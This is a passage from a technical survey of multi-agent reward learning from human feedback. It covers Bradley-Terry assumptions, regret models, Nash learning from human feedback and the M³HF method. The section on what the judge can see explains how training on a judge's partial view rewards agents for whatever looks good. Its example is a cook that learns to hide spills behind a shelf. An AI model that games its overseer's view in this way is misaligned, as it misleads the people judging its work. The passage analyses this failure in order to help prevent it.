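MAGPIE's last step adds up the agents' fitted rewards, which can be on different scales however much data is collected. Each fitted reward is in units of the labeller's noise, so an agent whose labeller answers more consistently gets larger numbers. The bound that Mu and colleagues prove for finite data assumes the same scale for every agent. In the small kitchen, the two ways of splitting the jobs give cooks A and B rewards of 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, a total of 5 either way. If A's labeller is more consistent and A's fitted rewards come out twice as large, the totals become 8 for the split A prefers and 7 for the one B prefers. The planner then gives A the onions, even though neither cook's preferences have changed.

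## What a comparison is assumed to reveal about a person

Fitted rewards come in units of the labeller's noise because the Bradley-Terry formula treats every answer as a noisy report of a return. A learner that applies the formula to recorded play accepts five premises:

- A fixed reward function lies behind the person's answers.
- The person judges a recording by the sum of the rewards in it.
- The chance of a wrong answer depends only on the difference between the two sums.
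- The person sees everything in the recordings that affects the rewards.
- Given the rewards, the labels for different agents are independent.

The main experiments with people had a single agent on the screen, so we mostly have to work through examples to see how a false assumption affects a game.

### A fixed reward

Assuming a reward function is useful in practice because the learner can then calculate what each agent would get from moves that nobody recorded, which it can't do from a list of preferred recordings alone.

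Even if such a reward function exists, comparisons may not single it out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can fit the same data, however much of it there is. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions give the same optimal policies for a single agent, or the same equilibria in a game, which can be a harder condition to meet.

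Suppose the person watching the small kitchen never made a mistake. The labels would show that cook A most prefers to fetch onions while B fetches dishes, then the reverse, then a clash. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit those labels, but so do 3, 0.1 and 0. Both ways of splitting the jobs are equilibria under either set of rewards. In the equilibrium where the cooks randomise, however, B fetches onions with probability 0.6 if A's middle reward is 2 and about 0.97 if it is 0.1. Under Bradley-Terry, information about the size of rewards comes entirely from the person's mistakes, so estimates of those sizes depend heavily on the assumption about errors.

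Answers can also change while the person's wishes stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators adjusted their answers when they believed the answers would train a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. One response is to treat a comparison as a survey question and test its wording and layout. A more radical response is to give up the reward function and work with the preferences directly, which also handles preferences that run in a cycle.

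### Good decisions with bad outcomes

In a Markov game, an agent's return is the sum of its rewards. People may not judge recordings by that sum, because it doesn't measure whether the agent made good decisions. Suppose a goal in football is worth 3 to both players. Player A has the ball and can shoot, with a 20% chance of scoring, or pass to B, whose placed shot would go in half the time. Passing is the right decision. In one recording, A passes and B's placed shot goes wide. In another, A shoots and happens to score. The returns are 0 and 3, so if people are assumed to judge by return, Bradley-Terry predicts that a person will prefer the recording with the pass only 5% of the time.

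Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption the *partial return* model, because it counts only the rewards inside the recorded stretch. They propose that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far the choices in a recording fell short of the best available:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

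$V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected return from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the highest expected return after taking action $a_t$ there. The model keeps the Bradley-Terry curve but replaces return with negated regret.

Passing to B is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and A had no better option, so the pass has zero regret. The placed shot was B's best choice and missed by bad luck, so the whole recording with the miss has zero regret. In the recording with the goal, A's own shot was worth only 0.6, which is 0.9 less than the pass, so that recording has a regret of 0.9.

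For tasks without chance events, Knox and colleagues use a simpler expression that depends only on the rewards collected and the values of the first and last states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate model, the change in expected return:

$$\sum_t R(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0).$$

Here $s_T$ is the last state in the recording. When chance plays a part, this expression counts luck and regret doesn't.

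| Model | Pass, then a miss | Solo shot, then a goal | Chance of preferring the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Change in expected return | −1.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 0.9 | 71% |

When recordings are scored by change in expected return, cutting the recording just before B shoots raises the pass's score to 0. The chance of preferring the pass to the lucky goal then rises to 18%.

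To test regret against partial return, Knox and colleagues showed people short recordings of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Apart from minor extras, each step cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Participants learned these rewards, drove the van themselves, and compared 40 to 50 pairs of recordings. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

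Each model's score is its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answers. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the answer a person gave. Answers of "same" pull both percentages toward 50%. Regret described people better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

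The choice of model mattered more for what the van learned. With the first batch of answers, the partial return model led to worse driving than random moves, and Knox and colleagues collected a second batch specifically to help it. On the combined data, both models led to near-optimal driving once they had about 180 answers. With fewer answers, the regret model did so more often.

Partial return has a further weakness when episodes vary in length. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step doesn't change comparisons between recordings of equal length. This is harmless in Overcooked, where every episode lasts 400 steps. But the van's trip ends on arrival, so if the learned reward is +1 per step instead of −1, the best plan under that reward is never to arrive.

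The van's environment had no chance events, so regret and change in expected return were the same there. The experiment is good evidence that people care where a recording starts and ends, but it can't show that they forgive bad luck, as the football example requires.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change people's answers to fit a model. Showing participants the regret or return of each recording brought their answers close to the corresponding model, though this requires knowing the rewards that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training people to follow a model also worked. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant only for some models in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, their answers stopped conforming to one of the models, possibly because the exercise was too tiring. A designer can therefore partly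 teach people to judge by regret, though this takes some effort.

### Regret with more than one agent

Suppose B had tried a spectacular volley, which scores only 10% of the time, instead of placing the shot. The regret of the recording rises from 0 to 1.2, which is worse than the 0.9 for A's lucky goal. But A's pass was as good as before. To clear A, the model has to calculate regret for each agent separately:

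$$\mathrm{regret}_i(\tau) = \sum_t \Big[\max_{a_i'} Q_i(s_t,a_i') - Q_i(s_t,a_{i,t})\Big].$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s action at step $t$, and $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return from an action if it plays its best afterwards while the others follow policies $\pi_{-i}$. If B places shots, the pass has zero regret. If B always volleys, the pass is worth 0.3 and A's own shot 0.6, so the pass has a regret of 0.3. A label for A therefore depends on what the judge expects from B. When agents have different rewards, the game may also have several equilibria that the judge could use as the standard, and each can give a different regret.

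*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a related problem, in which people answer according to regret but the learner assumes partial return. The learner then mistakes each step's negated regret for its reward. With one agent and perfect data, the best policy is still optimal under this mistaken reward, because its total is zero and any policy that makes a suboptimal choice gets less.

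In a game, the mistake can keep causing harm after another player changes strategy. Suppose the labels for A come from matches in which B placed its shots, and the learner gives A a reward of 0 for passing and −0.9 for shooting. If B later switches to volleys, A would do better to shoot, but its learned reward still favours passing because the learner treated a judgement about B's earlier play as A's own preference.

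### Errors and options

Economists and psychologists have long used the logistic curve to describe choice, calling it the Luce-Shepard rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from the modest assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. The rule gives the most random choice probabilities that meet this condition.

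They then apply it to many kinds of feedback. A person chooses an option $c$ from a set $C$, and a *grounding* function $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour. The probability of the choice is

$$\Pr(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c'))\big)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With two recordings and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. In the kitchen, other kinds of feedback look like this:

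| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have shown | The run itself |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | The run up to that moment followed by standing still, or the full run |
| "Good" or "bad" | The two buttons | What the cook did, or what the person had expected |
| A sentence | Everything the person could have said | A run drawn at random from those that fit the sentence |

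Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner often has to guess which options the person had, and that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. Other agents make the guess harder. Suppose a person demonstrates cook A's job and walks the long way round the counter. The learner starts with even odds on whether A's reward is one point higher for the long way or for the short way. With $\beta = 2$ and both routes open, the demonstration raises the probability that the long way has the higher reward from 50% to 88%. But if cook B was blocking the short way, the person had no choice, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

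Carelessness can also distort the fitted rewards. Suppose people compare runs worth 2 and 5 with a run worth 0, but answer one comparison in ten at random because they aren't paying attention. The fitted values are then about 1.7 and 2.8, because occasional mistakes on easy pairs make the runs look closer in value than they are.

This is enough to change a decision. A plan with an even chance of 5 or 0 is worth 2.5 on average, more than a certain 2. On the fitted scale, the plan is worth 1.4 and the certain outcome is worth 1.7, so the learner wrongly picks the certain outcome. Adding the rate of careless answers to the model as another unknown fixes this case if people are equally careless about every pair.

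The curve also implies a fixed relationship between comparisons that real preferences need not follow. If people choose $x$ over $y$ 73% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 73% of the time, the formula implies that they choose $x$ over $z$ 88% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) cites an example by Bertrand and colleagues in which scores of this type get the order wrong even though the preferences contain no cycle.

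An invented example shows the effect. Suppose people choose $x$ over $y$ 51% of the time, $x$ over $z$ 51% of the time, and $y$ over $z$ 99% of the time. A majority prefers $x$ to either alternative. But if the data contain all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores put $y$ first and predict that people choose $y$ over $x$ two times out of three. If the data rarely pair $y$ with $z$, $x$ comes first, so the learned reward depends on which comparisons were collected.

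### What the judge believes and what the judge can see

People often judge a recording by what they think will happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, prefers a step to the left. A learner that assumes that preferences reflect regret, and has a correct model of the grid, will infer a large reward on the left.

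Marklund and Van Roy instead score a recording by its *bootstrapped return*, $\sum_t R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$, where $V$ is the person's own estimate of future reward, accurate or not. The learner fits $R$ and $V$ together, and the false belief about the grid ends up in $V$.

The recovered $R$ provably matches the person's goals under two main conditions. First, some reward function must express those goals. Second, the person must imagine every recording continuing according to one consistent picture of the environment and of the agent's behaviour. The tests used simulated choices rather than people. In a game, $V$ would also have to reflect beliefs about how the other agents play. The model still counts outcomes, so it counts the miss against A's pass if the recording includes it.

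Fitting $V$ helps with a judge's mistaken beliefs about the future, but not with events during the recording that the judge can't see. Suppose cook A works in view of the camera and a shelf hides cook B. Careful work has a return of 2. Fast work has a return of 3, or −1 if the cook spills something, which happens half the time, so its average return is 1. A judge who counts only visible spills penalizes A's spills but not B's. B's fast work therefore always looks like a 3, and the labels favour it over B's careful work 73% of the time. The learner concludes that A should work carefully and B should work fast, even though the cooks differ only in whether the camera can see them.

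A judge who knows how often fast cooks spill can allow for the shelf by valuing B's fast work at 1. More generally, if $o(\tau)$ is the part of the recording that the judge sees, the label reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{judge}}\big[R_i(\tau) \mid o(\tau)\big],$$

the return the judge expects given that view. The learner mistakes this for the return itself, and training then rewards an agent for whatever looks good. The judge's allowance can also go out of date. If B learns to work fast without spilling, the judge keeps marking it down. If A learns to step behind the shelf before spilling, the judge gives it too much credit.

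When a judge's view is blocked, the simplest fix is to move the camera. Letting people answer "can't tell" also helps, though Knox and colleagues offered that option and then left those answers out of their analysis. A learner could instead model what the judge sees and believes, but it can't infer this from comparisons alone, because labels from a judge with a blocked view can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

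### One judge for several agents

Fitting each agent's reward separately works well if every agent has its own teacher, but it is riskier if one person watches two recordings and labels them for both agent A and agent B.

A distracted judge may get both agents' labels wrong in the same direction. Each agent's fitted reward is still right on average, because it uses only that agent's labels. But if the learner adds the agents' rewards, as MAGPIE does, the errors no longer partly cancel. With two agents and fully shared errors, the variance of the total is double what it would be if the errors were independent, so the learner needs twice as many comparisons for the same precision.

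It is worse if the judge lets one agent's result affect the label for another. The two food stalls' shares of the crowd always add up to 1. If the judge gives both shares equal weight when labelling for the first stall, every day scores 0.5 and every label is equally likely to go either way. The learner then can't find out which dish people want, even if the data include the days when the stalls sold different dishes.

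Using different judges for different agents removes the shared distraction, but each judge still watches the whole game and can be influenced by the other agent's result. Preventing that requires a clear question about one agent. The weak effects of question wording in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that judges may also need some training.

### Preferences that run in a cycle

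None of these repairs helps if the preferences don't come from a reward function. Suppose three equally large groups compare three ways of running the kitchen. One group ranks them $x, y, z$, another $y, z, x$, and another $z, x, y$. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a randomly chosen person prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$, each with probability 2/3.

Under Bradley-Terry, a probability of 2/3 means that the returns differ by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so following the cycle back to $x$ would require $x$'s return to be about 2.1 higher than itself. With equal data on each pair, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, as Munos and colleagues note, but a population can have them even if no individual does.

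Their reply is to make the comparison itself the payoff in a game between two policies for the same system. Policy $\pi$ receives $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its outcome to that of its rival $\pi'$. The people have no moves in this game and only supply the payoffs. The learner looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

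The two payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, which is as tractable as a zero-sum one. Two copies of $\pi^*$ form a Nash equilibrium. In the example, a policy that always picks $x$ loses two thirds of the time to one that always picks $z$. Against an equal mix of all three, any option wins with probability $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac23+\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac12$. No policy can beat the equal mix more than half the time, so the equal mix is the equilibrium.

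Each of these policies directs both cooks, so cook A may still have a reason to abandon its part even when the policies are in equilibrium. This doesn't matter if a designer controls both cooks, but it does if the cooks have their own goals.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward model does. In their example, which has a cycle of the same strength, the three groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. The reward model favours a single option, and the policy trained on it always picks that option. If the imbalance goes slightly the other way, the policy switches completely to a different option. The equilibrium changes smoothly, and with the original split it picks the three options 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

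People might still dislike the mix. With the three rankings above, each group gets its last choice a third of the time, and the payoff records which outcome a person prefers but not how strongly.

### Nash learning from human feedback

The method that Munos and colleagues call Nash learning from human feedback starts with a preference model. It takes two outcomes as input and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other, without giving either a score of its own. They then add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the system as it was before this training:

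$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here $\tau$ is the penalty's weight, not a trajectory. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which lies closer to $\mu$ than an equilibrium of the original game might.

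Training a policy against itself can make it cycle. Suppose it picks $x$ 60% of the time and $y$ and $z$ 20% each. Against this mix, $z$ wins 57% of the time and $y$ 43%, so the policy moves toward $z$. Once $z$ is common, $y$ does well, and once $y$ is common, $x$ does well again.

The algorithm Nash-MD damps this motion by training against a blend of the current policy and the reference. Write $u$ for an outcome and $\eta_t$ for the size of the step in round $t$. Each round consists of two operations:

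$$\bar\pi_t(u) \propto \pi_t(u)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\mu(u)^{\eta_t\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(u) \propto \bar\pi_t(u)\,\exp\big(\eta_t\,\mathcal{P}(u \succ \bar\pi_t)\big).$$

The left-hand formula makes the blend, and the right-hand one raises the probability of outcomes that do well against it. If the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas many methods for games only guarantee that the average of all past policies converges. Not having to store old versions saves a lot of memory when the policy is a large language model. The proof assumes exact preference probabilities and a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. Halving $\tau$, which lightens the penalty, multiplies the bound by four.

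Munos and colleagues tested neural-network versions of the method on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version won 60% of comparisons against a model trained the standard way, on a reward model, and 59% against one trained by plain self-play. They present the experiment as an illustration and caution that the comparison with reward-based training isn't entirely fair, because the two approaches depend on different learned models. The experiment is also weak evidence that the method serves people with cyclic preferences, because no people judged the summaries.

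Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to using an average as the payoff because policies with the same expected win rate can fail in very different ways. A policy that wins 60% of the time on every kind of request has the same average as one that wins two thirds of the time on nine requests out of ten and always loses on the tenth, perhaps one where a bad answer is dangerous. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with measures that give extra weight to bad results and show that self-play still finds an equilibrium. In their experiments, safety improved without a significant loss in ordinary win rate.

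### Preference games with many steps

A conversation or a shift in the kitchen unfolds over many steps. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, extend the idea to a two-player Markov game with a constant sum. Two rival policies receive the same opening prompt and then hold separate conversations of $H$ turns. At turn $h$, one policy has conversation so far $s_h$ and gives answer $a_h$, while its rival has $s'_h$ and gives $a'_h$. The learner solves

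$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr\big([s_h,a_h]\succ[s'_h,a'_h]\big)\right].$$

At every turn a judge compares the two conversations up to that point, and the two policies' payoffs for the turn add up to 1. A policy's answer affects only that policy's conversation, so the payoffs are the only link between the two policies. The state of the whole game is the pair of conversations, but each policy sees only its own conversation.

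In 2024, Lior Shani and colleagues studied multi-turn dialogue using a single comparison of the finished conversations. Their algorithm, MTPO, also converges to the equilibrium of the game with a penalty. But Munos and colleagues note that how fast it converges depends on the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any answer, which can be tiny in a language model.

Comparing at every turn gives the learner more information about where a conversation went wrong, but it also brings back the assumption that judgements add up. Suppose one policy is preferred for three turns and then gives a disastrous final answer, so that everyone prefers its rival's conversation as a whole. If the preference at each turn is certain, the first policy still wins the game by 3 points to 1, whereas a single comparison at the end would give its rival the win. Wu and colleagues drop the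 fixed reward function but keep a sum over time, so the football problem can recur in a different form.

They propose two algorithms, MPO and OMPO. MPO raises the probability of answers that lead to more expected wins over the remaining turns. OMPO also adjusts for the rival's expected next change by using twice the latest payoffs minus the previous ones. To reach an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, MPO needs a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, and OMPO needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many updates with MPO but only twice as many with OMPO. Both results require exact payoffs and a fixed number of turns. On ten small grid worlds where the researchers could calculate everything exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

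The dialogue experiments used MPO and OMPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Another model made the comparisons, and a third scored the results from 1 to 10. Training raised the average score from 6.22 to 6.74 with MPO and 6.78 with OMPO. The best baseline, which compares whole conversations, reached 6.58. On two sets of mathematics problems, OMPO raised average accuracy from 70.5% to 72.8%, about the same as a method that needs a stronger model to find the first wrong step in each solution.

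However, these results provide little evidence about planning over many turns, because the dialogue experiments saved computation by estimating the value of an answer from the comparison at that turn alone. When Wu and colleagues included the later turns for MPO, the win rate against the original model was slightly higher in the first two rounds of training but ended up about the same.

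## Human messages that change the rewards during training

Training a team from comparisons is slow. Zhang and colleagues used 9,600 comparisons for Overcooked, and the agents could not learn from any single one what to do differently. A person could explain that in one sentence. *M³HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by pausing training at most five times to ask a person for a remark and turning each remark into an extra reward.

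### Adding a speaker to the game

Their model, the Multi-phase Human Feedback Markov Game, is the tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{N},\; S,\; A,\; P,\; R,\; \gamma,\; \mathcal{U},\; \pi^h \rangle.$$

The first six entries are a Markov game in which all the agents in the set $\mathcal{N}$ share one reward function $R$. The new entries are $\mathcal{U}$, the set of things a person might say, and $\pi^h$, the person's own policy for the task. Training runs in *generations*. At the end of generation $k$ the person watches the agents and makes a remark

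$$u_k = f(\pi^h, \pi_k^1, \dots, \pi_k^n),$$

where $f$ stands for whatever process leads from the difference between the person's policy and the agents' policies to a sentence. In the next generation, agent $i$ trains on

$$R^i_{k+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + R^i_{\text{hf}}(s,a,u_k).$$

The rewards stay fixed within a generation, so the agents face an ordinary Markov game in each one, and the new model is a sequence of these games. But the first message can change the type of game, because once it alters one agent's reward, the agents no longer share the same goal. The best team policy may then no longer be an equilibrium. Only certain kinds of added reward are guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged.

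### One generation in the salad kitchen

Wang and colleagues test the method in a version of Overcooked with three chefs on a 7-by-7 grid. The chefs chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad to a marked counter. Each chef sees only the 5-by-5 square around it. The chefs can take single steps or choose longer actions, such as "get the onion", that take several steps.

A generation starts with 5,000 episodes of training. The chefs learn with IPPO, a version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. Training then pauses, and the person watches a video of the chefs playing with their current policies. In Wang and colleagues' example, the person says, "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion."

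A language model, GPT-4o, sorts the remark into instructions for particular chefs and instructions for everyone. It then picks a template from a fixed list and fills it in. The templates include the distance between two things, a reward for a certain action, a reward when an object reaches a certain state, and penalties for time or energy. The onion remark becomes

$$R_{\text{onion}}(s,a) = -\lVert \text{position of red chef} - \text{position of onion} \rVert_2 .$$

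If the chef stands at (1, 1) and the onion lies at (4, 5), the reward for that step is −5. Moving one square closer, to (2, 1), raises it to about −4.5, and carrying the onion raises it to 0.

The formula does not quite match what the person asked for. "Responsible" suggests that the other two chefs should leave the onion alone, but the formula adds nothing to their rewards. "Getting" the onion ends once the red chef has it, but the formula keeps penalizing that chef for every step spent away from the onion, even when another chef is chopping it. The formula must also use the right chef's position. The published version uses Agent 1's, but in the published prompt Agent 1 is green and Agent 2 is rose. If a program mixed them up, it would penalize the wrong chef for being away from the onion, and a lower score might be the only sign of the mistake.

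Each chef has a pool of reward functions, which at first contains only the original reward with a weight of 1. When a new function joins as number $M$, the program updates the weights like this:

1. The new function gets the weight $1/M$. (The algorithm listing uses this value, while the main text has $1/(M+1)$ if read literally.)
2. Every older weight $w_m$ shrinks to $w_m\,\alpha^{M-m}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.
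3. The program divides all the weights by their sum.
4. If the team's return under the *original* reward has risen, the newest weight goes up by $\beta$. Otherwise it goes down by $\beta$, but not below zero.

The last step has to come after the next round of training, not before it as in the listing, because the step compares the old policy with one trained on the new reward.

Wang and colleagues give no values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so this example uses $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The onion reward is added with a weight of 0.5, and the weight of the original reward shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.4, gives 0.64 for the original reward and 0.36 for the onion reward. The red chef then trains for a generation on $0.64R + 0.36R_{\text{onion}}$. If the team then earns more on the original reward, the onion reward's weight rises to 0.46. Otherwise, it falls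 to 0.26.

These weights are a poor guide to how much each reward matters, because the rewards come in different units. A chef that stays four squares from the onion for all 200 steps of an episode loses about 286 points, even at the onion's lower weight. A correct salad earns 200 points, which is about 129 at the original reward's weight. A single remark could therefore outweigh the task it was meant to help with.

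### Results with human remarks

Wang and colleagues tested their method on three kitchen layouts and two recipes, with three random seeds for each combination. In all six combinations, it beat IPPO without feedback, the related algorithm MAPPO, and the average of two earlier methods designed for the longer actions. They then tested the method with parts removed in one of the harder combinations, a partitioned kitchen and a salad of lettuce, onion and tomato.

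| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Feedback only once, at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Raw remarks turned directly into rewards | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Language model sorts remarks, no adjustment of weights | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Sorting the remarks, adjusting the weights, and returning to the person after the chefs have improved all seem to help. The gaps are large compared with the variation between seeds, but that variation reflects only the luck in training. A different person might have made different remarks, and the plus-or-minus figures don't measure how much that would change the results.

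A separate comparison reports a return of 164.8 ± 1.2 for the full method after 400 training iterations. This comparison uses the same kitchen and recipe and also averages three seeds. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the return is so much higher than 102.7. Perhaps one figure is a score at a single moment and the other is an average over training, but this is a guess.

The method's lead over IRAT depends on which of the two figures is used. IRAT combines a team reward with individual bonuses. With a simple handwritten bonus for picking up or chopping any ingredient, it scored 68.9 at iteration 400 and 94.9 ± 10.7 at iteration 1,000. A score of 164.8 with human remarks is far above IRAT's final result, but 102.7 is close to a tie.

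The score of 164.8 is also hard to reconcile with the 43.1 for feedback given once. A generation lasts 200 iterations, so by iteration 400 the chefs have trained on only one round of remarks in that case too. Timing may explain some of the difference, since a person who comments at the very start has seen only untrained chefs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the four figures in the table are best compared only with each other.

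Wang and colleagues also don't report who gave the feedback, how many people took part, or how well they knew the game. No experiment compares experts with beginners, although the paper presents the method as usable by people with different levels of expertise.

In a larger test, simulated five-a-side football, the method beat the other methods on most measures, including the share of matches won. The human remarks included advice that players should run into space. The person typically watched only the first 60 seconds of a four-and-a-half-minute match, so even a good judge would miss poor play in the second half.

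### Bad remarks, and a program in the person's place

To simulate useless feedback, Wang and colleagues had the "person" claim in every generation that the chefs were making their salads successfully and had nothing to improve. The trained team ended up slightly below IPPO without feedback. This is reassuring, but the test was mild because "nothing to improve" gives the language model hardly anything to turn into a reward. The experiment didn't include a confident wrong instruction, such as telling the green chef to guard the delivery counter, which could do more damage.

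They also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 vision-language model (a program that takes in images as well as text), and gave it the same videos at one frame per second. It missed the real faults, which were that the chefs used the wrong vegetables and didn't cut and mix them before serving. Instead, it gave vague advice about coordination, which is hard to turn into a reward, and the team barely benefited. Such models have improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence about what a current one could do.

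More recently in *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) instead use language models to help sort recordings of teamwork into expert and weaker play, and a team then learns by imitation. The model only has to recognise good play, not propose a repair. In *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, Mattson (2026) still describes methods for learning from corrections and preferences as not fully extended to several agents.

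### How well the weights filter bad advice

The fourth step of the weight update is the method's main defence against bad remarks, but it can't distinguish the effect of good advice from ordinary learning. In the partitioned kitchen, IPPO without any feedback scored 19.2 at iteration 400, then rose to 23.1, 23.2 and 27.4 at the next three checkpoints. A worthless but harmless remark made before any of those three checkpoints would have gained weight because the chefs were still learning. A fairer test would train a second copy of the team without the remark and compare the two, though this would take more computation.

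Having several agents creates a further problem because the chefs share the original reward, so the change in return is the same for all three. If one round of feedback gives two chefs good instructions and the third a bad one, and the score rises, all three new rewards gain weight, including the one based on the bad instruction.

The decay in the second step can work against the filter. The original reward is the oldest function in the pool, so its weight shrinks the most. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, suppose four remarks in a row lower the score and the program detects each drop. The original reward still ends up with only about 30% of the total weight, and the four bad remarks have the other 70%. With $\beta = 0.4$, the weight of each bad remark would drop to zero as soon as the score fell. The method's protection therefore depends on the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which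 Wang and colleagues don't report.

They do state a general result about robustness. Write $J(\pi_K)$ for the team's expected return under the original reward after $K$ generations, and $\Delta r_j$ for the gain from the $j$-th helpful remark. The result is

$$J(\pi_K) - J(\pi_0) \;\ge\; \sum_j \Delta r_j - (\delta - \epsilon),$$

where $\delta$ doesn't depend on $K$. In words, the team keeps the gains from all the helpful remarks and suffers at most one limited loss from the bad ones.

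The published proof concludes only that the expected return falls by no more than $\epsilon K$. This bound no longer includes the gains, and the possible loss grows with every generation. The proof also assumes that the errors in people's remarks average out to zero, which won't be true of someone who has misunderstood the recipe. For comparison labels, Nika and colleagues allow a fraction of the data to be wrong in any way. Finally, the proof analyses a rule that shrinks the newest weight, while the method shrinks the older ones.

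One reason to doubt the stronger claim is that lowering a weight changes what the chefs will train on next but doesn't undo what they have already learned from a bad reward. If a second bad remark arrives before they recover, the losses can add up. Saving the old policies and restoring them whenever the score drops would come closer to the promised guarantee.

### What the model assumes about the person

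The person's policy $\pi^h$ is part of the tuple, but the person never plays, and no step of the algorithm uses or estimates $\pi^h$. It serves to justify the assumption that the person starts out better at the task than the agents. This assumption seems stronger than necessary, since people can often spot a mistake in a game they play badly.

With several agents, part of a good team plan can be bad advice on its own. In the small kitchen game, suppose cook A fetches onions and cook B fetches dishes, but the person would swap their jobs. If the person tells only A to switch, both cooks fetch dishes, and neither earns anything until B switches too.

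The rule $f$ that produces remarks could be anything. Under Bradley-Terry, the learner can treat each answer as evidence about a hidden reward and become more certain as answers accumulate. Without a specified $f$, the learner can't do this, so it takes each remark as an instruction and relies on the language model to guess what the person meant. It also can't learn from silence. If the person never mentions the green chef, that chef may be doing well, or the person may not have been looking.

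Wang and colleagues' most consequential assumption is that the original reward is correct and known, and is hard to learn from only because points for a finished salad come so rarely. This assumption lets them use the reward to judge the remarks. But people often comment because the reward has left something out. Suppose the watcher says, "Blue chef, wait until the others are clear of the cutting board," to prevent accidents that the reward doesn't penalize. If waiting means that the team finishes two fewer salads in every hundred episodes, the average return falls by about 4, and the program lowers the weight of the safety instruction, just as it would for a confused remark that reduced the return by the same amount.

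The method can therefore help agents with a task that the designer has described correctly, but it can't reliably correct a wrong description. To do that, the program would need to distinguish remarks that are tips for scoring points from those that are requirements, which hold even when following them lowers the score. The person could label each remark, though Wang and colleagues don't include this option.

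### Advice that leaves the rewards alone

Messages can also influence learning without changing the rewards. In *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) study advisers that suggest an action in the current state. Their method works in general-sum games and gives each agent at most one adviser. They mostly have programs in mind, such as trained policies or the physics models that help firefighters predict how a fire will spread. A person could also advise, because an agent that gets no suggestion uses its own policy.

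Each agent $j$ keeps a table of values $Q^j(s,a)$, its estimate of the return it will get if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. It also keeps copies of the other agents' tables to predict what they will do. At every step it follows the adviser with some probability, tries a random action with another, and otherwise picks its best reply to the predicted actions. It then updates

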